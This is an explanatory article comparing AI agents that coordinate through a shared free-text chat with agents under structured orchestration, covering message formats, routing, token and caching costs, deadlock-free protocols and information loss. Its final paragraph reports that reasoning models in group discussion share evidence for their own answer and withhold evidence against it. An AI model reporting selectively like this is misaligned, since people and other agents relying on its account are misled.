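# AI Agents Coordinating Through a Shared Free-Text Chat, Compared With Structured Orchestration

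## What is a shared agent chat, and what is the alternative?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a terminal. When developers assign several agents to one job, the agents need a way to divide the work and learn what the others have done. In a freeform shared chat, they write to a channel that all of them read, with no prescribed message format or speaking order. The alternative is structured orchestration, in which program code or a lead agent (the orchestrator) determines who does what, who reports to whom, and in what form. Most working systems mix the two, but people use the word "chat" for very different systems in which agents write prose, so readers can't tell from the word how much structure a system has.

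### What an agent has in front of it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The agent receives a task, writes a plan, and then acts by producing a short block of text in a set format that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the output as text. The agent reads the output, revises the plan if necessary, and acts again. An agent fixing a bug may repeat this loop many times, opening files, editing them and running tests.

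At any step, the model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier reasoning. The context has a limited length and belongs to one agent. Adding a fact to it does not change the underlying model. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of a prompt announcing that Google has a new chief executive. The model will use the name for the rest of that session, but the next user's session will not include it.

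Two agents running on the same model therefore don't automatically know about each other's work. If agent A renames a function that agent B's code calls, B can find out only by reading a message that mentions the change or by opening the altered file. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), which describes how the Claude developer's staff work alongside agents, states that for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." This also applies to messages in a shared chat, which each agent sees only if software puts them into its context.

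### Form, route and the place of the work

The designer of such a system has to make three separate decisions: what a message looks like, who receives it, and where the team keeps the current state of the work.

A message between agents can be free prose, or it can be typed, with named fields that each hold a set kind of value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a typed message. It has fields for the sender, the receiver, the time, the message being answered, and the type, which must be one of eight words such as "request", "propose" or "failure". A program can reject a message that lacks a sender or has an unknown type. The example also has a content field written in ordinary language, so a typed message can contain any amount of prose. Such mixtures are normal. Sander and colleagues classified nine open-source protocols in current use and found that every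 one meant for communication between agents carried both text and structured data. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026), a benchmark for the instructions given to teams of agents, also includes a "semi-structured" category between free and structured messages.

*MASBench* (2026), which tests agents that each see only part of a simulated world, uses a message format between free text and full structure. Each message has three parts. The first is a line that the software fills in by rule with the sender's identity, position, load, goal and intended action. The second reports an observation, which must come from the available evidence. The third, the only free-text part, is one short sentence from the language model. The software rejects messages with invented quantities or unsupported coordinates. Such checks are much harder to run on a paragraph of prose.

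Whether a message goes to the whole team (a broadcast) or along fixed paths is separate from whether it is typed or free text. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) varies the two independently. Each agent holds an encrypted message and the decoder for another agent's message. To succeed, an agent must get its message to the agent with the right decoder and get the plain text back. Agents may write only to their direct neighbours, in a chain, a ring, a star around one hub, or two groups with links only from one group to the other. *CypherMAS* ran every layout once with typed messages and once with free text. Even the free-text runs differ from a shared chat, because no agent may broadcast. Typed messages can also be broadcast, as in the example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which accepts "broadcast" in the receiver field.

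A team of agents also has to track the state of the work: which tasks are open, who has taken them, and what the latest version looks like. If the team leaves this in the chat, an agent that needs to know whether anyone is repairing the login page must read back through the messages, and the one it finds may be out of date. With a task list and a set of files, the agent can look up one line instead. Anthropic describes an engineering leader who inherited a large backlog and put two sets of agents on it. The first set read every item, checked whether anyone was already working on it, and scored each unowned item for complexity. The second set took the items of low and medium complexity from the resulting list and wrote the code changes. Anthropic doesn't mention any need for the two sets to discuss the list.

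An experiment that compares "chat" with "orchestration" may change the form of the messages, how they are routed and where state is stored all at once, so any of these changes could explain a difference in the results.

### Group chats with a manager

Several products called "group chat" are only partly freeform. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building teams of agents, rightly lists group chat under "orchestrations". The agents write free prose and all see the full conversation, but a central orchestrator picks the next speaker. It can call on the agents in a fixed order, use a language model to choose, or follow rules that the developer has written. In the documentation's worked example, a copywriter agent and a reviewer agent take turns on a slogan for an electric car, up to a maximum of five turns. A variant stops the conversation as soon as the approving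 agent's message contains the word "approve". An agent that notices something urgent can't say so until the orchestrator calls on it.

Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an engineering report on a retailer's chatbot, describes the same arrangement. A manager controls who speaks, when the conversation ends and when a human comes in. The engineers compared it with a router, which sends each request to exactly one agent, and a coordinator, which calls several independent agents and merges their answers. They chose the coordinator. They argued that group chat conversations become hard to manage and that the agents' contexts become too dependent on one another as the team grows. They also had concerns about its speed but give no measurements of it, so this is engineering judgement.

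A fully freeform chat has no such manager, so any agent may write to everyone at any time, about anything. Arguments for or against "agent chat" that rest on a product like Microsoft's apply to free prose and shared history, but they provide little evidence about what happens when nobody controls who writes and when.

### From blackboards to AutoGen

The idea of a shared space that every participant reads is about fifty years old. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system developed at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s, interpreted connected speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary and got 90 per cent of its test sentences right. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe it in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* as a collection of independent programs that did jobs such as recognising words or parsing phrases. The programs never addressed one another directly. Each wrote its guesses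 into a common database, called the blackboard, and ran when an entry appeared that met its conditions. Every entry had a level (syllable, word, phrase), a label from a fixed set, a position in time and a credibility rating. The blackboard was as open as a chat, but its entries had to follow a fixed structure. Programs also communicated by doing the work, because a new guess about a word was both a message to the other programs and a piece of the solution.

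The alternative to a shared chat is to standardise messages between named parties, as researchers on software agents did in the 1990s. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) sets out a format in which each message opens with a performative, a word for the kind of act the message performs. A request for the price of IBM shares opens with "ask-one" if the sender wants one answer and "ask-all" if it wants the whole set. Other fields name the receiver, the language of the query and the vocabulary it assumes. The software that handles the message ignores the content, except to find where it begins and ends. The standards body FIPA (2002) produced a successor, FIPA-ACL, which has thirteen fields, including a conversation number and a deadline for the reply. Only the performative is compulsory. An agent that cannot process a message can answer "not-understood",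 a reply that a chat channel does not guarantee.

Bădică and colleagues credit these languages with making the sender's intention explicit and letting machines verify the exchange, but describe FIPA's attempt at standardisation as a failure. The languages were rigid. All agents had to share a vocabulary in advance, and they coped badly with anything their designers had not foreseen. Language models seemed to remove this difficulty. One agent can now ask another in ordinary language to find out how much an item costs, and the receiver infers that this is a request. However, developers gave up predictability, since the receiver may infer something else.

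Two widely cited systems from 2023 took up the two older ideas, and Meiklejohn (2026) describes both in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*. AutoGen is a framework in which every participant, whether a model, a person or a tool, sends and receives messages in the same way. Developers can combine participants freely, and in groups a manager picks the next speaker, either by asking a model or by following fixed rules. MetaGPT replaces dialogue with prescribed documents. Its agents play five roles from a software company, from product manager to tester, and produce requirements, a design, a task list, code and tests. They publish these to a common pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds it needs. The system then runs the tests and allows up to three further attempts if they fail. Because it has a common space and entries of a set kind, MetaGPT is closer to Hearsay-II than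 to a chat. However, Meiklejohn points out that if two MetaGPT agents edited the same file, nothing in the framework would stop one from overwriting the other's work.

### Where agents share a channel now

The clearest public example of a shared agent chat is the AI Village, run by AI Digest. It began in April 2025 with four agents that had computers and a group chat. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it. Later goals included building personal websites and making a daily puzzle game, with very mixed results. By November 2025 the village was running four hours a day, and newer models had replaced some of the older ones.

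Shared agent channels came into use in workplaces during 2026. At Anthropic, agents work alongside staff in channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and have their own credentials, memory and tools. New channels are open to the whole company by default so that agents can search them. Messages are free text, but much else is fixed, and teams write rosters that state what each human and each agent owns. In one codebase, separate agents sort incoming feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report on progress, each on its own schedule. Anthropic presents this as advice from experience and does not compare it with other arrangements. It also sells the tools involved, including a feature for teams of agents in its coding product, Claude Code.

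Slack itself followed in August with Slack Code, which lets people call in coding agents from several companies, according to *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026). Tagging an agent in a conversation opens a channel for that project, where colleagues can watch and steer. The company's selling point is that the whole team sees the work. The conversation is freeform, but the state of the work is kept in separate tabs, which hold a running plan and the diffs (the exact line-by-line differences between two versions of a file).

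### Two different losses

When agents put their work into messages, information can be lost to both the other agents and the people in charge. Fidelity is how closely what the receiver can recover from a message matches what the sender knew or did, and low fidelity affects the other agents. Observability is how well a person can work out from the available records what a system did and why. When it is low, the people in charge are affected.

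Either can fail without the other. An agent might test a repair on two of three databases and write in the channel that the repair is tested and working. Fidelity is poor because the next agent builds on a claim that is too strong, but a person can still count two test runs in the action log, the record of tool calls and file changes. If the agent instead passes on the complete test results as a file and writes only "done, over to you", the next agent can recover everything, but a person following the work through the channel learns almost nothing.

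Typed fields alone do not make a message accurate. A false "status: tested" field would mislead the next agent as much as the sentence did. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivering and formatting messages, but limited support for asking what a message meant or verifying it.

*CypherMAS* gives some evidence that the message format that helps agents succeed can differ from the one that helps an observer diagnose their errors. Kostromin and colleagues tested eleven models that anyone can download, in teams of 25 agents. Compared with typed messages, free text raised the average share of agents that succeeded for seven models and lowered it for four. With free text, the share rose from 55 to 96 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B on the chain, but fell from 89 to 77 per cent for Gemma4-31B on the ring. Each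 figure is an average of three runs, and some results varied widely between runs. The puzzle also required agents to pass on a string of characters with no meaning to misread. Typed messages let a program automatically sort errors into misrouted, dropped and duplicated messages, while free text made failures harder to trace, even for the models that succeeded more often with it.

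## How does the same job run in a chat and under orchestration?

In this invented example, a shop in New York exports its orders to a file every night, and a developer assigns three agents to improve the export. Agent A changes the dates from New York time to UTC, the world's reference time. Agent B adds a column with the currency of each order. Agent C writes the program that reads the file and adds up each month's sales. The developer gives each agent instructions only for its own part, so C's context doesn't mention UTC.

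### In the chat

A converts the dates, runs its tests and calls a tool that posts "dates are fixed" to the channel. C is halfway through a step when the message arrives, so C reads it only at the next step.

Some systems then push the message, meaning the software puts it into C's context whether or not C asks for it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for Claude Code's team feature, describes one such system. Each agent has a mailbox file on disk, and the software automatically delivers whatever other agents write to it. The product has no common channel, so to reach everyone, an agent has to message each teammate separately.

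Other systems leave messages in the channel until an agent fetches them with a tool. If C checks the channel a minute before A posts and then spends half an hour coding, it will write the whole program without seeing A's message. Late and unread messages are also a problem in experiments with coding agents. Kostromin and colleagues avoided this in their decryption puzzle by running all agents in rounds. At the start of each round, an agent receives what its neighbours sent in the previous round, and sending a message ends its turn. Coding work rarely fits into rounds, because one agent's step may take a second and another's ten minutes.

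When the message does reach C, it is added as text to C's context, after the instructions, the files C has opened and the output of its tests. Claude Code adds a note that the message comes from another Claude session and not from the user, so that one agent can't grant another a permission that only the user can give. Designers also choose how long a message stays in the context. De Carvalho Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, simulated a rescue mission in which every agent had to post to a shared channel after every action, and each message expired after one step. One-step expiry suits messages about where an agent is heading, which soon go out of date, but it would be a poor rule for the export, because the time zone matters for as long as anyone uses the file.

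Nobody decides who speaks next in a freeform chat, so B and C may both announce that they will update the shop's documentation before either has read the other's message. The orchestrator in Microsoft's group chat prevents this by sending each reply to all the other agents before it picks the next speaker, but this means the agents have to take turns. Microsoft's documentation recommends other arrangements for work that must be done in a strict order or that agents can do independently, and most of the export job is one of these two kinds of work.

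For example, a customer in New York might place an order at 21:30 on 31 March. New York is four hours behind UTC on that date, so A's new file lists the order at 01:30 on 1 April, with no time-zone label. C has read "dates are fixed", which could equally mean that badly formatted dates were repaired or that impossible ones were removed. If C assumes the times are in New York time, as the shop's address suggests, its program counts the order in April instead of March. The program doesn't crash, and any test that C writes on the same assumption will pass.

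A had the time zone in its context and in its script. C could have opened the script or asked, but nothing in the message suggested that anything was missing. Following Anthropic's advice to write things down where agents can find them would not have been enough, since A did write something down.

### Under orchestration

In the second design, the orchestrator is an ordinary program that starts A, then B, then C. A cannot finish with a sentence, because it has to fill in a typed handoff. Its first attempt looks like this:

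```
from:          agent A
to:            orchestrator
task:          convert order dates
status:        done
file:          orders.csv
file_version:  7
column:        order_date
date_format:   YYYY-MM-DD HH:MM
time_zone:
rows_changed:  48210
rows_skipped:  0
notes:         Dates are fixed.
```

Before any other agent receives the handoff, the orchestrator checks that every required field has a value and that the time zone appears on a list of recognised names. The empty field fails the check, so the orchestrator returns the handoff to A with an error that names the field. A enters "UTC" and the check passes. B then starts from version 7 of the file, adds its column and hands over version 8. C starts last, with both handoffs in its context.

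Under orchestration, C can't start until it has the time zone, and A and B can't overwrite each other's changes, a risk Anthropic's manual warns of when two teammates edit the same file. But C has to wait for A and B, whereas all three can start at once in the chat.

The check catches the mistake only because somebody foresaw that time zones would matter. The general-purpose message format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would have let it through. Its field for additional data is open-ended and empty by default, so a message with a sender, a receiver, the type "inform" and the content "dates are fixed" is valid. The accompanying code then turns the fields back into a few lines of labelled text, because the receiving model takes in text. The types can therefore catch errors only before delivery, and C can still misread what it receives.

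Many systems check only the format of a message and leave its contents free. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of up to 100 agents on tasks such as electing a leader. In each round, an agent writes to its direct neighbours by returning a flat JSON object, a standard notation for pairs of names and values. Each name is a neighbour and each value is a free-text message for that neighbour. If the JSON is invalid, as sometimes happens with smaller models, the software shows the agent the conversation so far, including its faulty answer, and prompts it to try again. This ensures that the software can route each message, but it doesn't check the wording, so "dates are fixed" would pass. Only the final answer has to come from a fixed set, such as "Yes" or "No" to whether the agent is the leader, because a program scores it.

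Typed messages on fixed routes don't prevent waste either. In the chain layout of the decryption puzzle, a team of 25 agents running on GLM-5.2 needed at least 624 model calls. With typed messages, it made 1,248 on average, and 45 per cent of its messages were duplicates, although the count varied widely over the three runs. With free text, the same model stayed close to the minimum.

Structure may make a team easier to tune. Bai and Shi used software to rewrite agents' instructions and concluded that this has more potential where messages follow an explicit shared structure. The effect of rewriting was unreliable overall, ranging from a gain of 24 percentage points in performance to a loss of 16, depending on the task and the team.

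### What the reading costs

Most of the computation in a chat goes into reading messages. Suppose the export job grows to eight agents, and each posts ten messages of 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Together they write 80 × 150 = 12,000 tokens. Each message goes to seven other agents, so the channel delivers 84,000 tokens. The experiments in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) also count every copy toward the sender's total. The receiver has to process every token the sender generated, so a message between two agents takes roughly twice as much computation as generating it alone, according to *Beyond tokens* (2026).

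Rereading adds far more, because an agent's context at each turn includes the transcript so far. The agent that writes the first message has nothing to read, the second has 150 tokens to read, and the last has 79 × 150 = 11,850. The sum over all 80 turns is 150 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 79) = 474,000 tokens, almost 40 times what the agents wrote. Because the total grows with the square of the number of messages, 160 messages would bring it to about 1.9 million. These totals count only the turns in which an agent posts. An agent that edits files for twenty steps between posts also rereads the transcript at each step.

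Caching makes the rereading much cheaper. The provider stores the processed beginning of a context and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for Claude Opus 5.5 costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs 0.05 times. Reuse costs 0.025 times for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.1 times for most older models.

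If the eight agents speak in a fixed order, each finds eight new messages since its last turn (counting its own), and the rest of the transcript is in the cache. Of the 474,000 tokens read, 90,600 are new and 383,400 come from the cache. At Opus 5.5's rates, this costs as much as 132,420 tokens at the normal price, or about $0.53 instead of the $1.90 it would cost without caching. Writing the messages costs another $0.24, so even with caching, reading costs more than twice as much as writing.

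These savings depend on timing. The stored copy lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request that last used it, and an agent running a long set of tests can easily miss that. If every agent missed it every time, each would pay the storage price for the whole transcript at every turn, and the total bill would equal 592,500 normal tokens, more than without caching. A one-hour copy costs twice the normal price to store, which brings the total to about 200,000. The beginning of the context also has to match exactly, so software that shortens or summarises old messages loses the stored copy from that point on. Caching doesn't shorten the transcript either, so C still has to find the line about dates among everything else.

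Under orchestration, one of the eight agents leads the other seven. In each of five rounds, the lead writes 150 tokens to each worker, and each worker replies at the same length. Together they write 70 messages, or 10,500 tokens, nearly as many as in the chat, but each message has only one reader. Each worker rereads only its own exchange with the lead, which adds up to 3,750 tokens over five replies, or 26,250 for all seven workers. The lead rereads everything at the start of each round and once more at the end, for a total of 31,500 tokens.

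| | Tokens written | Tokens delivered | Tokens read over all turns | Reading cost with caching, in normal-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat, eight agents | 12,000 | 84,000 | 474,000 | 132,400 |
| Lead and seven workers | 10,500 | 10,500 | 57,750 | 26,800 |

The lead's team reads about an eighth as much as the chat, and its reading costs a fifth as much once caching applies to both. Part of the saving comes from the lead handling seven replies in one turn. If it answered them one at a time and reread everything before each answer, the team's total would rise to 215,250 tokens. Batching does little for the chat. If all eight agents read and posted simultaneously in ten rounds, they would still read 432,000 tokens, because each agent reads everything. Shared files can reduce the reading further, since an agent opens only the ones it needs.

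Unlike in the chat, the workers get no updates directly from one another, so B learns about the time zone only if the lead mentions it.

### When pushing every message fails

Cheap rereading helps only while the transcript fits in the context. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of delivering messages when it doesn't fit. Under push, every message entered the context in order of arrival, and the oldest dropped out when the context was full. Under pull, messages waited in an inbox outside the context, and the receiving agent's own rules determined what it read and kept.

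In their main experiment, one agent organised between 2 and 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees who had private calendars. After two rounds of replies, the researchers picked an unfinished meeting at random, asked the organiser to propose new times, and counted how often it proposed times that an invitee had already rejected. With 20 meetings and the full history in its context, the organiser did this about 11 per cent of the time. This was almost as good as when it received only the conversation it needed, but it read 10.5 times as many tokens. With limited memory and push, the figure was 97 per cent, because the early rejections had dropped out of memory. It fell to 80 per cent when the software discarded the least active conversations whole instead of cutting the oldest messages, and to 58 per cent when the model chose which conversations to keep.

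The researchers set very low memory limits, between 375 and 1,500 tokens. A current model could easily hold the eight agents' 12,000-token chat, so the 97 per cent figure has little bearing on a short job and is more relevant to a channel that runs for weeks and fills up with test output. With only two meetings to organise, all the memory rules did about equally well. The researchers attribute push's failures mainly to the number of negotiations an agent has open, not to the size of the group.

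A second experiment suggests that a full history isn't always enough. An agent answered up to 20 invitations and had to avoid hours it had already promised to someone else. Even with every earlier reply in its context, it offered a promised hour in 60 to 69 per cent of cases. A compact list of the promised hours cut this to 28 per cent at 20 invitations. The equivalent for the export would be a short list of settled facts, including the date column's time zone, which C would read whatever else was in the channel.

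The best reading rule depends on how many messages the agent can read. The researchers gave an agent 32 messages, one of which mattered. When the agent could read only four, letting the model choose which to read based on one line per message found the right one 77 per cent of the time, and no other rule found it even half the time. This took nearly five times as many tokens as reading only the right message. When the agent could read sixteen, it found the right message every time by starting with those whose senders had attached a refundable deposit. This used about a quarter as many tokens as letting the model choose.

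The deposit rule also did well in simulated societies of 1,000 to 16,000 agents flooded with unwanted messages. With a good directory, a request still reached about 60 per cent of the agents it needed. Under push, requests reached none of them, but the researchers had deliberately sent enough junk to guarantee that. A spammer who pays double the deposit can defeat the rule completely. Spam isn't a concern for three agents working for one developer, so the results on memory matter more in their case. Those results come from simulated scheduling with one company's models, and the researchers found them sensitive to the wording of the instructions.

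### Generating programs that cannot deadlock

Fixed routes can fail too. Suppose the developer lets A and B work in parallel. A's program waits for B to settle the column order before it writes the file, and B's program waits for A's file before it settles the column order. Both programs then wait forever, which is called a deadlock. Testing can miss it if it happens only when messages arrive in a certain order.

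*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) rules out deadlocks by having the developer write a single program for the whole team instead of one for each agent. The program is based on message sequence charts, a standard notation from telecommunications in which each participant has a vertical line and each message is an arrow from one line to another. The statement "A sends the file description to C" covers both the sending and the receiving, so the developer can't write a program in which C waits for a message that nobody sends.

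Software then derives each agent's program by going through the team's program statement by statement. For every message, the sender's program gets an instruction to send, the receiver's gets an instruction to receive, and the other agents' programs get nothing. A local action, such as a model call or a test run, goes only into the program of the agent that performs it.

Decisions need more care. Suppose some old orders may have doubtful time zones. If A finds any, it sends them to a person, who checks them and sends corrections to C. Either way, A passes the file to B, which adds the currency column and sends the result to C. C can't tell from B's message whether corrections are also coming. If C handles whatever arrives first, it may finish the report before the person has finished checking. The language therefore assigns every decision to one agent, here A. The generated programs have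 A send a short control message to everyone involved in either branch, so C knows whether to wait for corrections. In a loop, the deciding agent likewise announces each time whether there will be another round.

Bollig and colleagues proved that programs generated this way are free of deadlock, meaning that from any point a run can reach, it can still finish. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The result doesn't depend on what the models write in their messages. It holds even when a model writes the team's program during the run, as long as that program passes the software's checks first.

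The proof treats each model call as a black box with fixed input and output types, and it assumes that every loop eventually ends. Bollig and colleagues leave it to future work to handle calls that never return. The proof does not cover whether the content is true. If C's program expects text, "dates are fixed" is valid even if the dates are wrong. "UTC" is also valid in the time-zone field, even if A forgot to convert half the rows.

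The proof also doesn't establish that the plan was right. Bollig and colleagues ran a small test in which models wrote plans for splitting an arithmetic expression among three calculators. The instructions said that the whole expression should evaluate to 0 if it involved a division by zero. GPT-4.1 produced a valid plan at the first attempt in all ten runs, and all ten plans ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per plan but got nine right. Ten runs with older models aren't enough to rank anything, but the wrong plans show that coordination can run flawlessly even when the idea behind it is mistaken.

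An approval step in the workflow would help only if someone reviewed the plan. In Claude Code, a teammate can work in a mode where it must submit a plan before it changes any files. It sends the lead a typed approval request, but according to Anthropic's manual, the software approves the request on arrival, without any review by the lead. The teammate's later edits still go through the usual permission prompts.

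### What the freedom buys

Suppose B, while reading the old export code, discovers that the accounts department has its own program that reads the same file and expects New York dates. After A's change, that program will put some orders in the wrong month, so the plan is bad even though every field in A's handoff is correct.

In the chat, B can object as soon as it finds this out. C can ask which date should decide the month of a sale, which nobody had considered when the job began. A can then offer to restore the old date column and add a second one in UTC, and C can change its program while still writing it. The developer doesn't need to have planned for any of this.

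Under the fixed route, A has already finished, and B has a form to fill in about a currency column. B can mention the problem under "notes", but the orchestrator doesn't check that field, and C, which receives the form next, has no authority over the export. A careful developer can plan for such cases with message types like "query" and "reject", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes. But the orchestrator would also need a route back to A and a rule for reopening finished work, and each such exception makes the system more like a chat.

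A free message can also combine things that a form would keep separate. In an example from the rescue simulation, an agent reports which victim it has just helped and notes where its two teammates are heading, so it chooses a victim neither is heading for. A status field would hold only the report. But agents may gain little from this freedom. In a two-agent coordination test in the same simulation, half of the models left at least one victim without help. The rest took 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps as agents that followed simple fixed rules and exchanged no messages. The models were small by current standards, with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

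Anthropic's manual recommends agents that message one another for research, code review and debugging, where they can challenge each other's findings. In one example, five agents investigate different explanations for an app that closes after one message and try to disprove each other's theories, since a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible cause. For work that has a fixed order or many dependencies, or that requires edits to the same file, the manual recommends a single agent, or helpers that report to a main agent. It gives no measurements for either recommendation.

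## How much is lost when an agent puts what it knows into prose?

In the export example, agent A had the time zone in its context but left it out of its message, "dates are fixed". In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Yi-Yun Chu and Xiaobin Shen set out three requirements for a message to work. Its form must have room for everything the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must choose the right facts (selection), and the receiver must draw the right conclusion from them (utilization). A's message failed on selection, since A could just as easily have written "dates are fixed, now in UTC". If the channel had accepted only a confidence score from each agent, the message would have failed on sufficiency whatever score A sent. If A had pasted its whole script and C had misread it, the message would have failed on utilization.

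Chu and Shen tested these requirements on artificial tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible answer. The agents mostly picked from numbered facts, and software copied their choices into messages unchanged. The results therefore concern what agents send and what others do with it, not how well agents phrase things.

### Two honest reports that carry nothing

Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, another knows which type the warehouse delivered, and they need to work out whether the two match. Both types are equally common, and the order and the delivery are independent. The first agent sees an order for type 1. Half of all deliveries are type 1, so it reports a 50 per cent chance of a match. It would have reported the same if the order had been for type 2. The second agent also reports 50 per cent, whichever type it saw. Both reports are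 correct, but a reader learns nothing from them about whether the types match. If the agents had instead written "ordered type 1" and "delivered type 2", the reader would know that they don't.

Chu and Shen measure this with the reporting loss:

I(Y; U | S, P*)

Y is the outcome, here 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. U is the agents' combined private evidence, here the two connector types. S is what every agent already knows. P* is the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own evidence. The whole expression is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning U would still reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows S and P*.

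The formula comes from log loss, a way of scoring predictions that takes minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The lowest average log loss achievable with given information equals the uncertainty that remains about Y, written H. Having the reports instead of the evidence therefore raises that minimum by H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U). Anyone with S and U can work out P*, so adding P* to the second term changes nothing. The difference becomes H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U, P*), which is the definition of I(Y; U | S, P*). For the connectors, the first term is log 2, or one bit, because the outcome is still a coin toss, and the second is zero. The reports therefore lose one bit, which is all the available information about the outcome.

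In other cases, agents lose nothing by reporting probabilities. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. Three agents all see the result of an inspection that is right 75 per cent of the time, and each has a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time and errs independently. The inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent combines the inspection (odds of 3 to 1) with its own sensor reading (7 to 3) and reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra copies and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97.4 per cent, which is what someone with all four readings would calculate.

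With this correction, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model matched the best possible prediction for every combination of readings. On a larger connector task that added capacity and temperature limits, the models got only 44 of 60 cases right with the same method. When software forwarded the specifications themselves, they got all 60 right. Both models had reported exact probabilities, so the 16 errors came from the format.

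A verdict in a chat, such as "looks compatible to me", has the same weakness. One suggested remedy is for the agents to keep talking. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) draws on theoretical work in which ideal reasoners repeatedly exchange beliefs and converge on a prediction that combines their information. More rounds would not help with the connectors, however, because neither agent would ever have a reason to move from 50 per cent.

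### Knowing what the other agent needs

It is hard for an agent to choose what to send when it doesn't know what the receiver is looking for. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual that listed, for 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needed service. Their messages could use 64 tokens in total. When a fixed rule sent entries from the top of the manual, only seven fit. The larger of two Qwen models got 74 of 100 cases right from those entries, but the needed entry was among the seven in only 29 cases, so many of the correct answers were guesses. When the first agent asked for the entry it needed and the second sent only that, both models got all 100 right.

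In theory, a question about one of 64 entries takes six bits, since 2⁶ = 64, and the answer takes one. Without a question, the agent with the manual has to send roughly 64 bits. Sending the whole manual was a problem only because each entry carried a label. When software packed the answers into a string of digits in an agreed order, even the 64-entry manual and the error code together took at most 33 tokens. The larger Qwen then got all 50 sampled cases right without needing to ask first.

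Asking first also took more than twice as much total computation, and it works only if the agent asks. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, didn't ask in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 cases right, compared with 37 when the other agent sent its entries without being asked.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Agents in a real team may not know that they hold different facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark for this problem based on a design that psychologists developed for human groups. The facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that individual members hold.

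In one of its 65 tasks, four agents choose where to send evacuees. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one fact the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge fire is blocking that truck. As with the connectors, each private fact is of little use without another. The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a road.

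Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. Human groups also did worse than people who had all the facts, scoring 38.5 per cent after discussion against 60.4 per cent on three of the tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 per cent in groups, which was lower than people, and 73.3 per cent with all the facts, which was higher.

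Li and colleagues varied the discussion in several ways on the same 18 tasks to find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to combine them.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an extra agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and objections, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
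| Every agent posts everything it has in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The facts were written in ordinary sentences, and the agents could use nearly all of them once they were in the channel. The loss here came from what agents left out rather than from the use of prose. Telling agents to share everything was less effective than having software post the facts for them. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 reached 46.7 per cent on three tasks. The exchange-then-decide version asked each agent for one or two relevant facts per round and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It recovered most of the loss without using typed fields or telling agents that their information differed.

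*Silo-Bench* (2026) found a different difficulty in its 1,620 experiments, where agents actively exchanged information but consistently failed to combine it. This is compatible with the HiddenBench result because a HiddenBench answer depends on only a few sentences, which are easy to combine once someone has posted them.

HiddenBench's models date from 2025, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tasks on nine models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash. Models that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful, partly because agents became less likely to adopt the majority's answer.

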